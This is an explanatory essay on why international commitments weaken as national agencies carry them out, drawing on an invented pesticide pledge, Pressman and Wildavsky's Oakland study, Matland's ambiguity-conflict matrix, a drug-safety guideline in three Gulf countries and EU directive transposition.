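# Why international commitments weaken when national agencies carry them out

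## What an implementation gap is and how it is measured

An implementation gap is the difference between what a government or company has committed to do and what it then does. The commitment may be legally binding, as in a treaty, or rest on the signatory's word, as in a declaration or code of conduct. Ministers and diplomats agree on most international commitments, but they rarely carry them out themselves. They leave that to implementing agencies, which are the national ministries, regulators, institutes and services that have to turn the text into action, usually alongside their other duties. Political scientists and public administration scholars have studied this handover since the 1970s, and they still disagree about how to measure the gap.

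### An invented pledge, stage by stage

Suppose 100 governments sign a pledge to test new pesticides before anyone may sell them. In a country where everything goes to plan, the agriculture ministry writes a rule that no new product goes on sale without a test certificate. Writing a commitment into a country's own law, policy or plan is called adoption. The finance ministry then pays for a laboratory and chemists to run it. The head of the pesticide regulator instructs staff on which products count as new, which tests to run and what to do when a product fails. Inspectors check importers and shops for certificates. Finally, importers and shopkeepers send products in for testing and stop selling the ones that fail.

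Different people act at each step, and any of them can do less than the previous step called for. For example, of 100 signatories, 80 might pass a rule, 60 fund it, 40 carry out inspections, and 25 see sellers change their behaviour.

| Stage | Signatories that reach it | Loss since the previous stage | Gap against the pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign the pledge | 100 | – | 0% |
| Pass a rule | 80 | 20% | 20% |
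| Fund it | 60 | 25% | 40% |
| Inspect | 40 | 33% | 60% |
| Sellers change behaviour | 25 | 37.5% | 75% |

For the same countries in the same year, the gap is 20% when measured by laws and 75% when measured by changed behaviour. Most countries that reach a stage go on to the next one, but only about a quarter complete all four (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.625 is about 0.25). Counting countries also gives a small island the same weight as a major agricultural producer. If the 25 countries that changed their behaviour include the largest pesticide markets, most of the world's new pesticides may go through a test despite the 75% gap.

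### Outputs, outcomes, compliance and effectiveness

An output is something an agency does, such as making a rule, running a laboratory test or carrying out an inspection. An outcome is the change this causes in the world, such as shops withdrawing a toxic product or, later, fewer poisoned farm workers. Van Meter and Van Horn (1975), in *The Policy Implementation Process*, similarly distinguished a programme's performance (how far the expected services reach people) from its impact on the problem. They pointed out that an agency can deliver every service and still change little because the policy was ill-conceived. O'Toole (2000), in *Research on Policy Implementation*, excludes ultimate impact from "implementation", while Daniel Mazmanian and Paul Sabatier include it, so one review of "implementation" may cover impacts that another leaves out.

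Compliance means doing what the text requires, and effectiveness means achieving its purpose. A signatory that tests every new pesticide complies in full, even if older products continue to poison people at the same rate. Another signatory might ban the most toxic products and halve poisonings but never build a laboratory. It would be in breach of the pledge, despite having done more to achieve the pledge's purpose. Strict requirements can even encourage compliance at the expense of effectiveness. Van Meter and Van Horn noted that strict conditions on American federal grants may lead state and local officials to concentrate on meeting the conditions to keep the money, while neglecting the programme's mission.

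The invented pledge has a real relative in FAO and WHO's *International Code of Conduct on Pesticide Management* (2014), a set of voluntary standards from the United Nations' food and health agencies that covers pesticides from production to disposal. Matthews, Zaim and colleagues (2011), in *Status of Legislation and Regulatory Control of Public Health Pesticides in Countries*, surveyed governments under an earlier version of the code. In 2010 WHO offices sent a questionnaire to 142 countries with, or at risk of, diseases that insects spread, and 113 answered. Of those that answered each question:

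- 84% had legislation for registering and controlling pesticides;
- 61% had published guidelines for registering public health pesticides, such as those used against mosquitoes;
- 50% had a national laboratory for checking pesticide quality;
- 41% enforced the health sector's pesticide regulations "to a large extent".

These figures resemble the invented ones, but they don't form a true cascade because they come from separate questions. A country with a laboratory may lack guidelines. National registration authorities filled in this part of the questionnaire themselves, and a regulator has little reason to understate its own enforcement, so the 41% is probably too high. The share of countries with a law drops from 84% to about 75% if the law must cover public health pesticides. Only 39% of the authorities had access to aggregated data on pesticide poisoning, so most had no direct way to tell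 whether their rules protected anyone.

It is also unclear what counts as a test. Only 57% of the countries that Matthews and colleagues surveyed required locally generated data before they registered a product. *Management of insecticides for use in disease vector control*, a study of six countries in Asia and the Middle East, describes registration offices that had few technical staff and took their risk data from the manufacturers. Such a country could keep the invented pledge if reading a manufacturer's file counts as testing, but not if a chemist has to analyze a sample. The measured gap would be much larger under the stricter definition, even if the country's practices stayed the same.

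### Binding and voluntary commitments

The Stockholm, Basel and Rotterdam conventions, which cover persistent pollutants, shipments of hazardous waste and trade in hazardous chemicals, legally bind the states that join them. The pesticide code is not legally binding, so a state that ignores it breaks no international obligation and at most disappoints other states.

Whether an international commitment is binding or voluntary matters less than one might expect once a country starts to carry it out. FAO and WHO designed their voluntary pesticide code for use within national legislation, so it can become a law that binds every pesticide dealer in a country. A binding treaty can go years without a domestic rule to implement it. Legal powers can also go unused. In the early 1970s, the US federal government could withhold money from a state that misused a grant, but Van Meter and Van Horn found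 that it seldom did, because doing so embarrassed everyone and damaged its only local ally. International bodies usually have less to withhold than the US government had.

### Why a gap is not the same as no effect

In the invented count, the pledge has a gap of 75%. To judge whether the pledge did any good, we would also need to know how many of the 100 countries would have tested new pesticides without it, which the table doesn't show.

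Let C be the number of countries that would have started testing without the pledge. The gap is the difference between what the text called for and what countries did, 100 − 25 = 75. The pledge's effect is 25 − C. If 5 countries would have started anyway, the pledge led 20 more to start, which may be a good result for a diplomatic conference. If 25 would have started anyway, the pledge had no effect, and the gap is still 75%. C could even exceed 25 if the pledge displaced a better scheme. A gap of zero doesn't show that a pledge had an effect either, because governments like to sign what they already plan to do. Researchers call the difference between a commitment and what a government would have done anyway the commitment's depth, and shallow commitments are easy to keep.

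Researchers cannot observe C directly, so they have to estimate it, for instance from similar countries that did not sign or from trends before the signing. Without such an estimate, they can easily credit a programme with changes that had other causes. Sabatier (1986), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*, gives the example of Kenneth Hanf's study of pollution control in the Netherlands, which concluded that energy policy and the market price of alternative fuels influenced what firms did about pollution more than the government's pollution control programmes did. An evaluator who started from those programmes and saw firms cleaning up would probably have called the programmes a success. Hanf's conclusion ranks the influences, but it does not estimate what the firms would have done without the programmes.

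### How implementation research began

The field grew out of disappointment with the Great Society, President Lyndon Johnson's social programmes of the 1960s. Most early work consisted of single case studies with gloomy conclusions. The best known is Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's 1973 book on a federal jobs project in Oakland, California. Van Meter and Van Horn, then at Ohio State University, thought that scholars had neglected the subject partly because they assumed that a policy, once made, would more or less happen, and partly because it is hard to study. Legislatures record their votes, but decisions inside an agency are difficult even to isolate, so a count like the invented one is unlikely to have a row for the regulator's instruction to its staff.

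Van Meter and Van Horn defined implementation as the actions of public and private individuals or groups that aim at objectives set in earlier policy decisions. In their account, it begins only after a government has passed a law and committed funds. Applied to the pesticide pledge, this definition excludes the 40 signatories that never reached that stage, so the implementation gap becomes 35 of the remaining 60, or 58%. That starting point is sensible for a domestic statute. For an international commitment, counting from the signature is better, because the signature comes well before any law or budget and a later start hides much of the loss.

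Their model has six variables that shape the link between a policy and its performance. With the pledge as the example they are:

- the policy's standards and objectives (does the text define "new" and "test"?);
- the resources that come with it, in money or other incentives;
- communication and enforcement between organisations, including technical advice, audits and sanctions;
- the character of the implementing agency, such as the size and competence of its staff and its political support;
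- economic, social and political conditions, for instance whether pesticide importers organise against the rule;
- the disposition of the implementers: whether they understand the policy, whether they accept it, and how strongly they feel.

In the model, standards and objectives affect performance only indirectly, through the messages that reach officials, the enforcement that the text permits, and the attitudes that officials form as a result. A well-drafted pledge should therefore achieve nothing if nobody explains it to the inspectors.

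Van Meter and Van Horn, following the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, wrote that implementation fails because implementers don't know what they should do, can't do it, or won't. Their example of implementers not knowing what to do is a 1965 American law that gave schools money for disadvantaged children. The statute and the early regulations didn't specify which programmes would qualify. According to a federal official, at least one state defined disadvantaged pupils as those who lacked skills in art, music and physical education, found through testing that nearly all its pupils qualified, and spent the money on those subjects. Federal officials later rewrote the regulations to specify basic skills such as reading and mathematics, and the state complied.

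The size of the measured gap also depends on when the evaluator looks. An early evaluator of this school programme would have recorded a failure. Sabatier complained in 1986 that most implementation research looked at only four to six years. He noted that the programme and France's university institutes of technology both looked better after a decade, once their supporters had learned from early mistakes.

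Van Meter and Van Horn also hypothesized that policies do well when they demand little change and the participants agree on their goals, and that agreement matters more than the amount of change. Later evidence has qualified part of this. Ladislav Cerych and Sabatier compared reforms of higher education in Europe and found that very small reforms also did badly, because they inspired too little commitment for anyone to push them through. Germany's attempt at a comprehensive reform of its universities provoked too much resistance. Britain's Open University did best, as an ambitious project that had limited consequences for other universities.

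### Loss against the text, or improvement on it

All the measures so far judge implementation against the original text. Researchers who work this way became known as top-down. They start from a decision, usually a central government's, and ask how far officials and the people it targets complied with it, and how far it met its objectives. In the late 1970s, a group of mostly European scholars began working in the opposite direction. Benny Hjern and colleagues in Berlin, who became the standard example of this bottom-up approach, started from the people dealing with a problem locally. In a study of small firms, they drew a random sample, asked managers about their most serious problems and whom they had contacted for help, and followed those contacts to banks, local agencies and national programmes. Government policy entered the analysis only where it made a difference to somebody.

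Top-down and bottom-up researchers can judge the same conduct in opposite ways. For example, a regulator that has pledged to test new pesticides might find its markets full of counterfeit old ones. (In the survey by Matthews and colleagues, 67% of countries called substandard or counterfeit products a major or moderate problem.) If the regulator assigns its few chemists to the counterfeits and delays testing the new products, a top-down researcher records a shortfall against the pledge. A bottom-up researcher asks whether the local change improved the policy, and may well decide that it did.

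This is partly a dispute about values. According to O'Toole's *The Theory–Practice Issue in Policy Implementation Research* (2004), top-down analysts tend to defend the consistent execution of political leaders' choices and see departures from it as a hijacking of democracy, while bottom-up analysts put more trust in the problem-solving of people far from the centre. O'Toole doubts that further research could settle this disagreement, which seems right.

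Sabatier, a leading top-down researcher, conceded that top-down researchers tend to neglect initiatives from below, struggle where many programmes overlap, and underestimate how local officials divert a policy to their own ends. He also dropped his earlier insistence on clear and consistent objectives, because very few programmes have them. Norway's regional colleges, for example, had to serve their region and also meet national academic standards. After ten years they rated "excellent" on very few counts but at least satisfactory on all of them, and an evaluation based on a single aim would have misjudged them.

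Sabatier argued that bottom-up researchers take the local situation as given and so miss how the centre shaped it. A researcher who interviewed officials of California's coastal commissions, for example, would find them sympathetic to conservation but would not learn that the law's drafters had distributed the power of appointment to get such officials. He also rejected the claim that making a policy and implementing it are one continuous process, because without an identifiable decision there is nothing to evaluate.

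In 2000 O'Toole wrote that nearly all analysts had moved past the dispute between top-down and bottom-up approaches, with evidence partly supporting both, though no consensus had replaced it. Sabatier's practical advice holds up well. He recommends working from the top down where one programme dominates and the average result is of interest, and from the bottom up where many programmes overlap and the variation between places needs explaining. The top-down method suits finding out how many of 100 signatories test new pesticides, but finding out why two regulators with the same rule and budget behave differently requires talking to the inspectors.

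## How a chain of approvals delays or stops a commitment

Pressman and Wildavsky's 1973 book, *Implementation*, argues that a programme can fail even when almost nobody opposes it, because many separate actors must agree and the small chances of each refusing accumulate. The argument is based on a domestic American case, but it applies to any commitment that has to pass through several offices.

### What happened in Oakland

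In 1965 the US Congress set up the Economic Development Administration (EDA), an agency in the Department of Commerce, to fund public works and business loans in areas with persistent unemployment. EDA picked Oakland, California, which had a reputation as the city most likely to have the next riot after the one in the Watts district of Los Angeles that year. In 1966 it announced about $23 million of projects there. It expected them to create 3,000 jobs, mainly for the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities.

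One of the main projects was an aircraft maintenance hangar, which the Port of Oakland, a local public agency, would build with EDA's money and lease to a private airline, World Airways. In return, the airline would hire unemployed local people. The prospects looked good. *Implementation*, Wicker's (1973) review of the book, describes a highly competent city manager, a port known worldwide for its container shipping, and local officials who had already given EDA detailed plans. Wicker was a retired realtor who had lived in Oakland for twenty years.

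World objected to any clause that would let EDA reclaim money if the airline hired too few people, so EDA settled for a written hiring plan. The training programme needed approval from World, EDA, a state agency and units of two federal departments. After nearly two years of reviews, one of the federal departments, Health, Education, and Welfare, vetoed it in 1968. That year the Port reported that the hangar would cost almost $5 million more than planned. EDA used the Port's request for extra money to press World for firmer hiring promises, then turned the request down in 1969. World replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer minority jobs. Architects did not get their contracts for the hangar until mid-1971, five years after the announcement.

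By then EDA had paid out roughly $10 million, and the projects had created fewer than 100 jobs, based on Pressman and Wildavsky's evidence. Few of those jobs went to the long-term unemployed.

Some people close to the programme disputed that it had failed. EDA's representative in Oakland had published a book in 1968 that, in Wicker's reading, presented the programme as a major success. After the *New York Times* reviewed *Implementation* favourably, Oakland's mayor, John Reading, wrote to the paper that a new port terminal and an industrial park had produced more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minorities. In *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, Miernyk (1977) found it difficult to judge between the two sides because the regular employment data covered five counties, not Oakland alone. Miernyk also reports that EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects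 in the city by the end of 1972. This figure is far above $10 million, perhaps because it covers more projects or includes money committed but not yet paid.

Even if the mayor's figure was right, it doesn't show that EDA created those jobs, since a port that already led in container shipping might have built the terminal anyway. But if the figure was right, the terminal and the industrial park may only have been late, unlike the hangar project, which clearly went wrong.

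### Thirty decision points and seventy clearances

*The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) describes a jobs programme that had funding, seemingly favourable local actors and little visible conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky therefore looked for the cause of its failure in routine, and called the reasons "of a prosaic and everyday character". People who wanted the programme to succeed also had other projects, rules and deadlines. EDA had set up a special task force of young staff to speed things up, but according to Miernyk the agency's Washington office apparently did not share the task force's urgency. Wicker took a darker view and saw petty jealousies between agencies.

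Pressman and Wildavsky went through the programme's history and counted the agreements it had needed. They found 30 decision points, moments when the programme needed an agreement to continue, and 70 clearances, each of which was one participant's consent.

If each participant agrees with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that all n of them agree is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. With 70 clearances:

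- at p = 0.99 the programme succeeds about 49% of the time;
- at p = 0.95 it succeeds 2.8% of the time;
- at p = 0.90 it succeeds 0.06% of the time, or about once in 1,600 attempts.

If each clearance has a 90% chance of being granted, seven are enough to bring the chance of success below one half. For a 90% chance of getting through all 70, each would need a 99.85% chance of being granted. This explains the phrase "amazing that federal programs work at all" in the book's subtitle.

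The Oakland case does not test this result. O'Toole observes that the study told a gripping story and then fitted a theory to it. The study counted the clearances only for a programme that had disappointed people. To find out whether needing 70 clearances puts a programme at risk, one would also have to count them for programmes that worked, some of which might well have needed just as many.

### Four ways to beat the odds

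Many federal programmes do work, which suggests that something in the calculation is wrong. The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 by taking the probability theory further. She argued that people who want a programme to succeed don't ask each participant once and give up at the first refusal. She described four tactics: persistence, packaging clearances together, building bandwagons, and reducing the policy.

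Asking again after a refusal has the largest effect. If an official agrees with probability 0.90 on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of two refusals in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Allowing a second attempt at each approval therefore raises the chance of getting it from 0.90 to 0.99, and the chance that the whole programme is cleared from 0.06% to about 49%. A third attempt raises these chances to 0.999 and about 93%.

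| Chance of agreement per attempt | One attempt per clearance | Up to two | Up to three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 49% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 2.8% | 84% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 0.06% | 49% | 93% |
| 0.80 | 0.00002% | 5.7% | 57% |

(Each figure is the chance that all 70 clearances come through.)

The assumption that each attempt is independent of the last is weak. An official who was too busy to agree this month may agree next month, but will refuse again if the law forbids the plan. In Oakland, the reviewers of the training plan negotiated for nearly two years, and the plan was still rejected.

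Packaging means asking participants to decide on several clearances at once. If the programme's managers could turn 70 clearances into 10 packages, each with a 90% chance of passing, the programme would have a 35% chance of success. That only works if a package of seven is no harder to pass than a single item, for instance because each participant gives way on one point to win another. If participants judge every item as they did before, a package of seven has a 48% chance of passing, and the programme's chance of success is again 0.06%. Packaging can also backfire, as it did when EDA in effect tied the Port's request for more money to World's hiring promises and got neither a financed hangar nor a better hiring plan.

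A bandwagon forms when each agreement makes the next one more likely. Suppose the first participant has a 10% chance of refusing, and each agreement cuts the next participant's chance by a tenth, to 9%, then 8.1%, and so on. The programme then has about a 36% chance of getting all 70 clearances. The order in which managers approach people matters a lot here, because most of the risk lies in the first twenty or so clearances.

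Managers can also cut parts of the policy so that it needs fewer clearances. Reducing the number from 70 to 20 at p = 0.90 raises the chance of success from 0.06% to 12%. But the parts they cut may be essential to the policy's purpose. Dropping the training programme in Oakland would have removed at least five clearances, but Miernyk points out that few of the unemployed had the skills that the projects required. Without training, the programme could build a hangar and still fail to help the unemployed people it was meant for.

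### What happens when clearances are linked

Pressman and Wildavsky's formula treats each clearance as an independent event with its own probability. In a real government, one cause often affects many participants at once. For example, a president who cares about a programme makes all of them more likely to agree, while a scandal makes them less likely to.

Suppose 100 programmes each need 70 clearances. Ninety have strong backing and get each clearance with probability 0.99, while the other ten have little backing and get each with probability 0.09. The average chance of a clearance is 0.90 (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09), the same as in the pessimistic calculation. But about 45 programmes will succeed, because most refusals fall on the ten that would fail anyway. In the extreme case, where all 70 participants follow one leader who agrees with probability 0.90, the chance of success is 90%, however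 long the chain.

Clearances can also conflict. For instance, an agency may only agree to a contract with a penalty clause, while the company may only agree to one without it. Each would sign some version, but there is no chance that both would sign the same one. EDA and World came close to this deadlock and avoided it only because EDA dropped its demand. Multiplying the separate probabilities that each party will agree makes such a programme look far more likely to succeed than it is.

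Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested Pressman and Wildavsky's model and concluded that its "proof" depends on its assumptions and computations, that its probability estimates have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of implementation. He also suggested that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on each other, whereas Pressman and Wildavsky had treated the need for joint action as the main difficulty. He could be right, partly because agencies that will need each other's consent again next year have a motive to be accommodating this year.

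The lack of evidence for p seems the most damaging of these criticisms. The result falls from 49% to 0.06% when p falls from 0.99 to 0.90, and nobody can tell those two values apart by reading a case history. The number of clearances also depends partly on how the analyst counts them. An analyst who records a department's consent as three clearances, one for each office that signed, makes the programme look less likely to succeed, even though the programme is the same. In a consistent calculation, p would have to rise as the analyst divides the steps more finely.

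Other things equal, a programme that needs more independent consents is still more likely to fail, and it is easy to underestimate how much more likely. The numbers are best read as an illustration of this more modest point.

### Delay and dilution

In the formula each participant says yes or no. The Oakland record contains a few plain refusals, such as the veto of the training plan. Much of the rest was delay, in which participants eventually agreed or simply went on talking, and dilution, in which they agreed to less. World's second hiring plan is an example of dilution, since a plan remained in force and promised fewer minority jobs. (A commitment can lose much of its content this way without a single refusal, often while officials are translating it into domestic procedure.)

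A yes-or-no count leaves out the harm done by delay, because a programme that finishes five years late still counts as a success. If 3,000 permanent jobs arrive five years late, the people waiting for them lose 15,000 years of work in total. If the jobs last only until a fixed date ten years after the promised start, the delay removes half the benefit.

Even a manager who keeps asking until everyone agrees can face a long delay. At p = 0.90, obtaining 70 clearances takes about 78 attempts on average. Only about eight of these are repeats, which is why persistence seems to take little extra effort in Bowen's terms. But if each attempt takes three weeks and the manager makes them one after another, the programme needs about four and a half years. It would need about four years even with no refusals, so most of the delay comes from the length of the chain.

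A long wait can then turn into a failure. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that an election, a budget cut or a change of leadership ends the programme. The programme then has a 48% chance of lasting four and a half years, even if every participant would eventually have agreed to it. If it ends before then, researchers who look for the cause might not find anyone who rejected it.

Managers can shorten the wait by seeking clearances at the same time. If they approached ten participants at once and each took three weeks to answer, seven rounds would take 21 weeks. This works only if no participant's answer depends on another's. That would have been hard in Oakland, where EDA's decision on the hangar's costs depended on World's hiring plan, and the hiring plan was of little use without trained applicants.

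Pressman and Wildavsky may have judged the Oakland programme too early. Their evidence covers roughly the first six years, and the mayor's claim of 5,000 jobs came after they published their book. If the claim was even half true, the programme's worst fault may have been that it was slow.

### The links an international commitment adds

The Oakland programme was easier in one respect than many international commitments, because EDA had a law and a budget before it announced anything. Van Meter and Van Horn start their analysis once both exist. A government that signs an international commitment often has neither a law nor a budget for it, so several more actors have to agree before it reaches that point.

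For the invented pesticide pledge, the links in a typical signatory would be roughly these:

- **Negotiation.** Delegations have to agree on a text. Where a conference works by consensus, any government can hold it up or ask for softer wording.
- **Signature.** A minister or head of government has to sign. For a treaty, the country usually has to ratify it as well, and many treaties bind nobody until a minimum number of countries have done so.
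- **Lead ministry.** Diplomats bring the text home, and some ministry has to accept it as its own work. Agriculture, health and environment ministries could each claim the pesticide pledge, or each leave it to the others.
- **Finance ministry.** Somebody has to pay for the laboratory. A request that misses the annual budget waits a year, even if no one objects to it.
- **Legislature.** If the regulator has no power to stop sales, parliament has to grant it, and the bill competes for time with everything else the government wants.
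- **Agency.** The regulator has to carry the pledge out. Only here does it begin to resemble the project in Oakland, with its own contracts, permits and disputes.

If the lead ministry, the finance ministry and the legislature each agree with probability 0.90, independently, only about 73 of 100 signatories would end up with a funded agency with legal powers. If each approval takes a year and must wait for the one before, that agency starts work three years after the signing. These probabilities are invented, like Pressman and Wildavsky's, and the same objections apply. The approvals are probably not independent, because a head of government who cares about the pledge can get all three bodies to act at once, while one who signed it for the sake of a successful summit may not try.

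The participants also differ from those in Oakland. EDA designed its programme and then stayed to argue for it. The people who negotiate an international commitment mostly work for the foreign ministry and soon move on to the next conference. Persistence, the most powerful of Bowen's tactics, depends on someone who will go back and ask again, and there may be no such person at home until a lead ministry has accepted the job.

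On the other hand, each of 100 signatories has its own chain of approvals, and a failure in one country need not stop the others. If one signatory's finance ministry refuses to pay for a laboratory, farm workers elsewhere still benefit from theirs. The expected result of such a pledge is an average across countries, which falls much more slowly than the chance that every country succeeds. If each signatory has a 73% chance of reaching a funded agency, the chance that all 100 do is practically zero, but the expected number is still 73. The long-chain arithmetic applies again where one country's failure spoils the result for the rest, for instance if traders can ship untested products in through the one port that doesn't check.

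Governments can also shorten the chain by making the commitment voluntary, as they have done with pesticides and more recently with AI safety. A voluntary pledge needs no ratification and often no new law, so it can take effect quickly. This applies Bowen's policy reduction to a whole agreement and has the same drawback. A regulator that skips the legislature and the finance ministry starts sooner but has only the money and legal powers it already had.

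## How domestic procedures rewrite a vague commitment

The pesticide pledge leaves open what counts as a test and what counts as new, for instance whether an old chemical in a new mixture is a new product. Officials who were probably not at the conference usually settle these questions when they write a regulation, an application form or a guideline for inspectors. If they decide that only new active ingredients count, the pledge might cover five products a year instead of a hundred, and the government could still say that it was keeping its promise.

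### Why negotiators leave terms open

Suppose that 40 of the 100 governments want laboratory tests and the other 60 will only accept a review of the manufacturer's file. A pledge to "analyse a sample in a laboratory" gets 40 signatures, while a pledge to "test" gets 100. Fowler (2023), in *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World*, describes the same trade in domestic lawmaking: policymakers leave controversial points undefined to reduce conflict, and the implementers then have to make sense of the text. (Pledges on AI safety have open terms too.)

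Policymakers may also like vague wording. Hill and Hupe (2025), in *Implementing Public Policy*, relate Hill's earlier argument that it lets them avoid a hard decision or blame the implementers for a failure. They add that the compromises behind a policy often continue while officials put it into practice. A group that lost the argument at the conference can therefore try again at home, where it may have more influence.

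In a famous example, the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools in 1954, and in 1955 it ordered desegregation "with all deliberate speed". Fowler recounts how Southern states used that phrase to justify their resistance, so many had no substantial integration until the late 1960s, after further rulings on how to carry it out. But those states would surely have resisted a firm deadline too, so we can't tell from this case how much of the delay came from the wording.

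In most research on international agreements, it is hard to tell whether poor compliance with a soft provision is due to its wording or its burden, because negotiators tend to use soft wording for the most burdensome provisions. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, largely avoid this problem by studying the Paris Principles, a set of standards for national human rights institutions. A handful of practitioners drafted the principles over a couple of days in 1991, and governments adopted the text in a non-binding UN resolution in 1993 without weakening it.

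Linos and Pegram compared 22 provisions across institutions in 107 countries. Some provisions say that an institution "shall" have a power, and others that it "may". They report in a summary for Good Authority, a political science site, that the chance of a country adopting a provision rose from 55% to 74% if the wording was firm, and stayed the same or fell if it was weak. Authoritarian governments in particular ignored the optional tasks or cut back on them. Chile, a democracy, set up an institution that cannot hear individual complaints. The minister who presented the bill defended this by pointing out that the Principles did not make that power indispensable.

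This is good evidence that wording matters even when nothing is binding, but it concerns optional wording rather than vague wording. What "may hear complaints" permits is clear, whereas officials can disagree in good faith about what counts as a test. The drafters may also have written "shall" for the powers they expected governments to accept, which would make the effect of the wording look larger than it is.

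### Matland's matrix

In 1995 the American political scientist Richard Matland proposed that two features of a policy, its ambiguity and its level of conflict, shape how officials carry it out. Ambiguity is how unclear the policy's goals are, or the means of reaching them. Conflict arises when several organisations have a stake in the policy and hold incompatible views of it. Coleman, Billings and colleagues point out in *Ambiguity and Conflict in Policy Implementation* that even a policy that everybody supports can be high in conflict if achieving one of its goals rules out another.

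The two features give four types of implementation. The examples come from *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective* (Bullock, Lavis and colleagues, 2021).

| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What mostly decides the result | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative | Low | Low | Whether the centre has the information, resources and sanctions it needs | Eradicating smallpox |
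| Political | Low | High | Who has the power to get their way | Public transit |
| Experimental | High | Low | Which local people and organisations take part | Head Start, a US programme for young children |
| Symbolic | High | High | Which coalition is strongest in each place | Setting up youth employment agencies |

Health officials fighting smallpox agreed on the goal and had a vaccine that worked, so success depended largely on supplies, staff and organisation. A plan for a railway line can be just as clear, but the people along the route may fight it. Few people object to helping young children prepare for school, but it's less obvious how a local centre should do this, so centres do different things. People who share the abstract goal of helping young people into work disagree about what a youth employment agency should do, and the outcome differs from town to town.

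Matland treated ambiguity and conflict as matters of degree, so the cells have no sharp boundaries. The pesticide pledge is ambiguous everywhere, but it would be closer to experimental in a country without a pesticide industry and closer to symbolic in one where importers are organised. Defining "test" precisely would move the pledge towards the political cell in the second country. The importers would still object, but outsiders could more easily see whether the regulator had given in to them.

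Coleman and colleagues report the criticism that the model doesn't explain why implementation happens or predict how implementers will behave. This criticism seems fair, because an analyst who already knows that a policy failed can usually find some ambiguity and conflict in it. The matrix is more useful for deciding what to examine, such as budgets and supplies in the administrative cell or local alliances in the symbolic one.

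Ambiguity can be welcome at first and awkward later. Coleman and colleagues studied an English programme that paid selected local health services, known as Vanguards, to develop new ways of joining up care. The national health authority told them that one size would not fit all and left the details open, but it also wanted standard models that the rest of the country could copy quickly. Local freedom made it easier to begin but harder to produce those models.

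### One drug-safety guideline in three countries

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, including after they have gone on sale. The Arab League adapted a guideline on it from a European one, and its members were due to implement the guideline by July 2015. *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait* (Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle, 2021) uses 2019 interviews with 56 people from regulators and drug companies to examine what the three governments had done with the guideline.

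Jordan turned the guideline into law and issued checklists with it. Its regulator started companies on simpler tasks first, such as forms for reporting side effects, then moved on to complex safety reports. One company employee recalled that inspectors mostly gave advice for the first year or two. Oman's regulator wrote a shorter national version that included only what it thought it could carry out. Kuwait's regulator sent companies a memo and asked for their comments only afterward. Some companies there did not know, for instance, whether to report medication errors, so each followed its own interpretation.

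Garashi and colleagues classify Jordan and Oman as administrative in Matland's model, and Kuwait as somewhere between experimental and symbolic. Staff numbers and dedicated budgets don't explain the difference, because each country had five full-time employees on the work (Kuwait also had a part-timer) and none had a dedicated budget. Experience might explain some of it, since Oman set up its monitoring system in 1992, Jordan in 2001 and Kuwait only in 2008. Kuwait's centre also still had no official recognition.

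The interviews measure opinions of the policy, which depended on where people worked. In all three countries the regulator's staff called their own policy clear, but in Kuwait many people in the industry disagreed. Officials who have decided what a term means may not notice that its meaning is still unsettled for everyone else. A clear procedure also didn't guarantee good monitoring, since people in all three countries said that doctors and others reported too few side effects.

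### How EU member states adopt directives

European Union directives provide much more evidence. A directive sets a result that every member state must achieve by a deadline, but leaves each state to write its own law to do so. Directives are therefore designed to be rewritten as states adopt them, a process lawyers call transposition.

*Complying with Europe* (Falkner, Treib and colleagues, 2005) follows six labour directives, on subjects such as working time and parental leave, through all 15 countries then in the EU, giving 90 cases. The directives suited a study of vague commitments because they combined binding minimum standards with recommendations and options that states could decline. In most cases, the state adopted the directive late, incorrectly or both.

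Falkner and colleagues sorted the countries into three "worlds of compliance":

- In the world of law observance, which includes Denmark, Finland and Sweden, governments usually adopt a directive on time and correctly even if it is inconvenient.
- In the world of domestic politics, which includes Germany and the United Kingdom, the result depends on whether the governing parties and powerful interest groups like the directive.
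- In the world of neglect, which includes Greece and Portugal, officials often do little until the European Commission, the EU's executive, takes action against them.

A second project, which Falkner, in *Fighting Non-Compliance with EU Equality and Social Policies*, acknowledges, looked at both adoption and application in newer member states. It led the researchers to add a world of "dead letters", where parliaments pass the right law and then little happens. (This is a form of decoupling.)

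The political scientist Dimiter Toshkov questioned the typology in 2007, using statistics on how long states take to adopt directives. *In Search of the Worlds of Compliance*, the reply by Falkner, Hartlapp and colleagues, disputes delay as a measure and discusses what data a proper test would need. The objection has merit, because average delay can hide why states are late. Suppose one government adopts directives it likes 2 months late and those it dislikes 38 months late, while another adopts every directive 20 months late. If the first likes half of them, both have an average delay of 20 months, even though the first is late because of politics and the second because of neglect. A state can also adopt a directive quickly but incorrectly. Still, it is easy to find a pattern when sorting 15 countries into groups after seeing how they handled six directives in one field, and a pattern in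 labour law may not hold for banking or waste.

In December 2025, the EU's single market was covered by 1,022 directives, according to the European Commission. The average member state had not fully adopted 1.1% of them, up from 0.8% a year earlier, and only 13 of the 27 states met the target of 1% or less. Overdue directives were 9.7 months late on average, down from 11.9 months, partly because many deadlines had only just passed.

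The average gap was only 1.1% because nearly all of these directives are old enough for the slow states to have caught up. For the seven directives with deadlines in the previous three months, the gap was 61.9%. Seven directives in 27 states make 189 possible adoptions, of which about 117 were missing. Across all the directives, roughly 300 of about 27,600 possible adoptions were missing, so fewer than 1% of the directives accounted for more than a third of the shortfall. EU law can therefore appear to hardly work or to work almost always, depending on whether an observer looks only at new directives or at all of them.

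States can be late in adopting a directive even when its wording is precise. A revised directive on work permits for people from outside the EU shortens a procedure to 90 days, yet the European Commission's notice *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* lists 17 states that had not reported adopting it in full.

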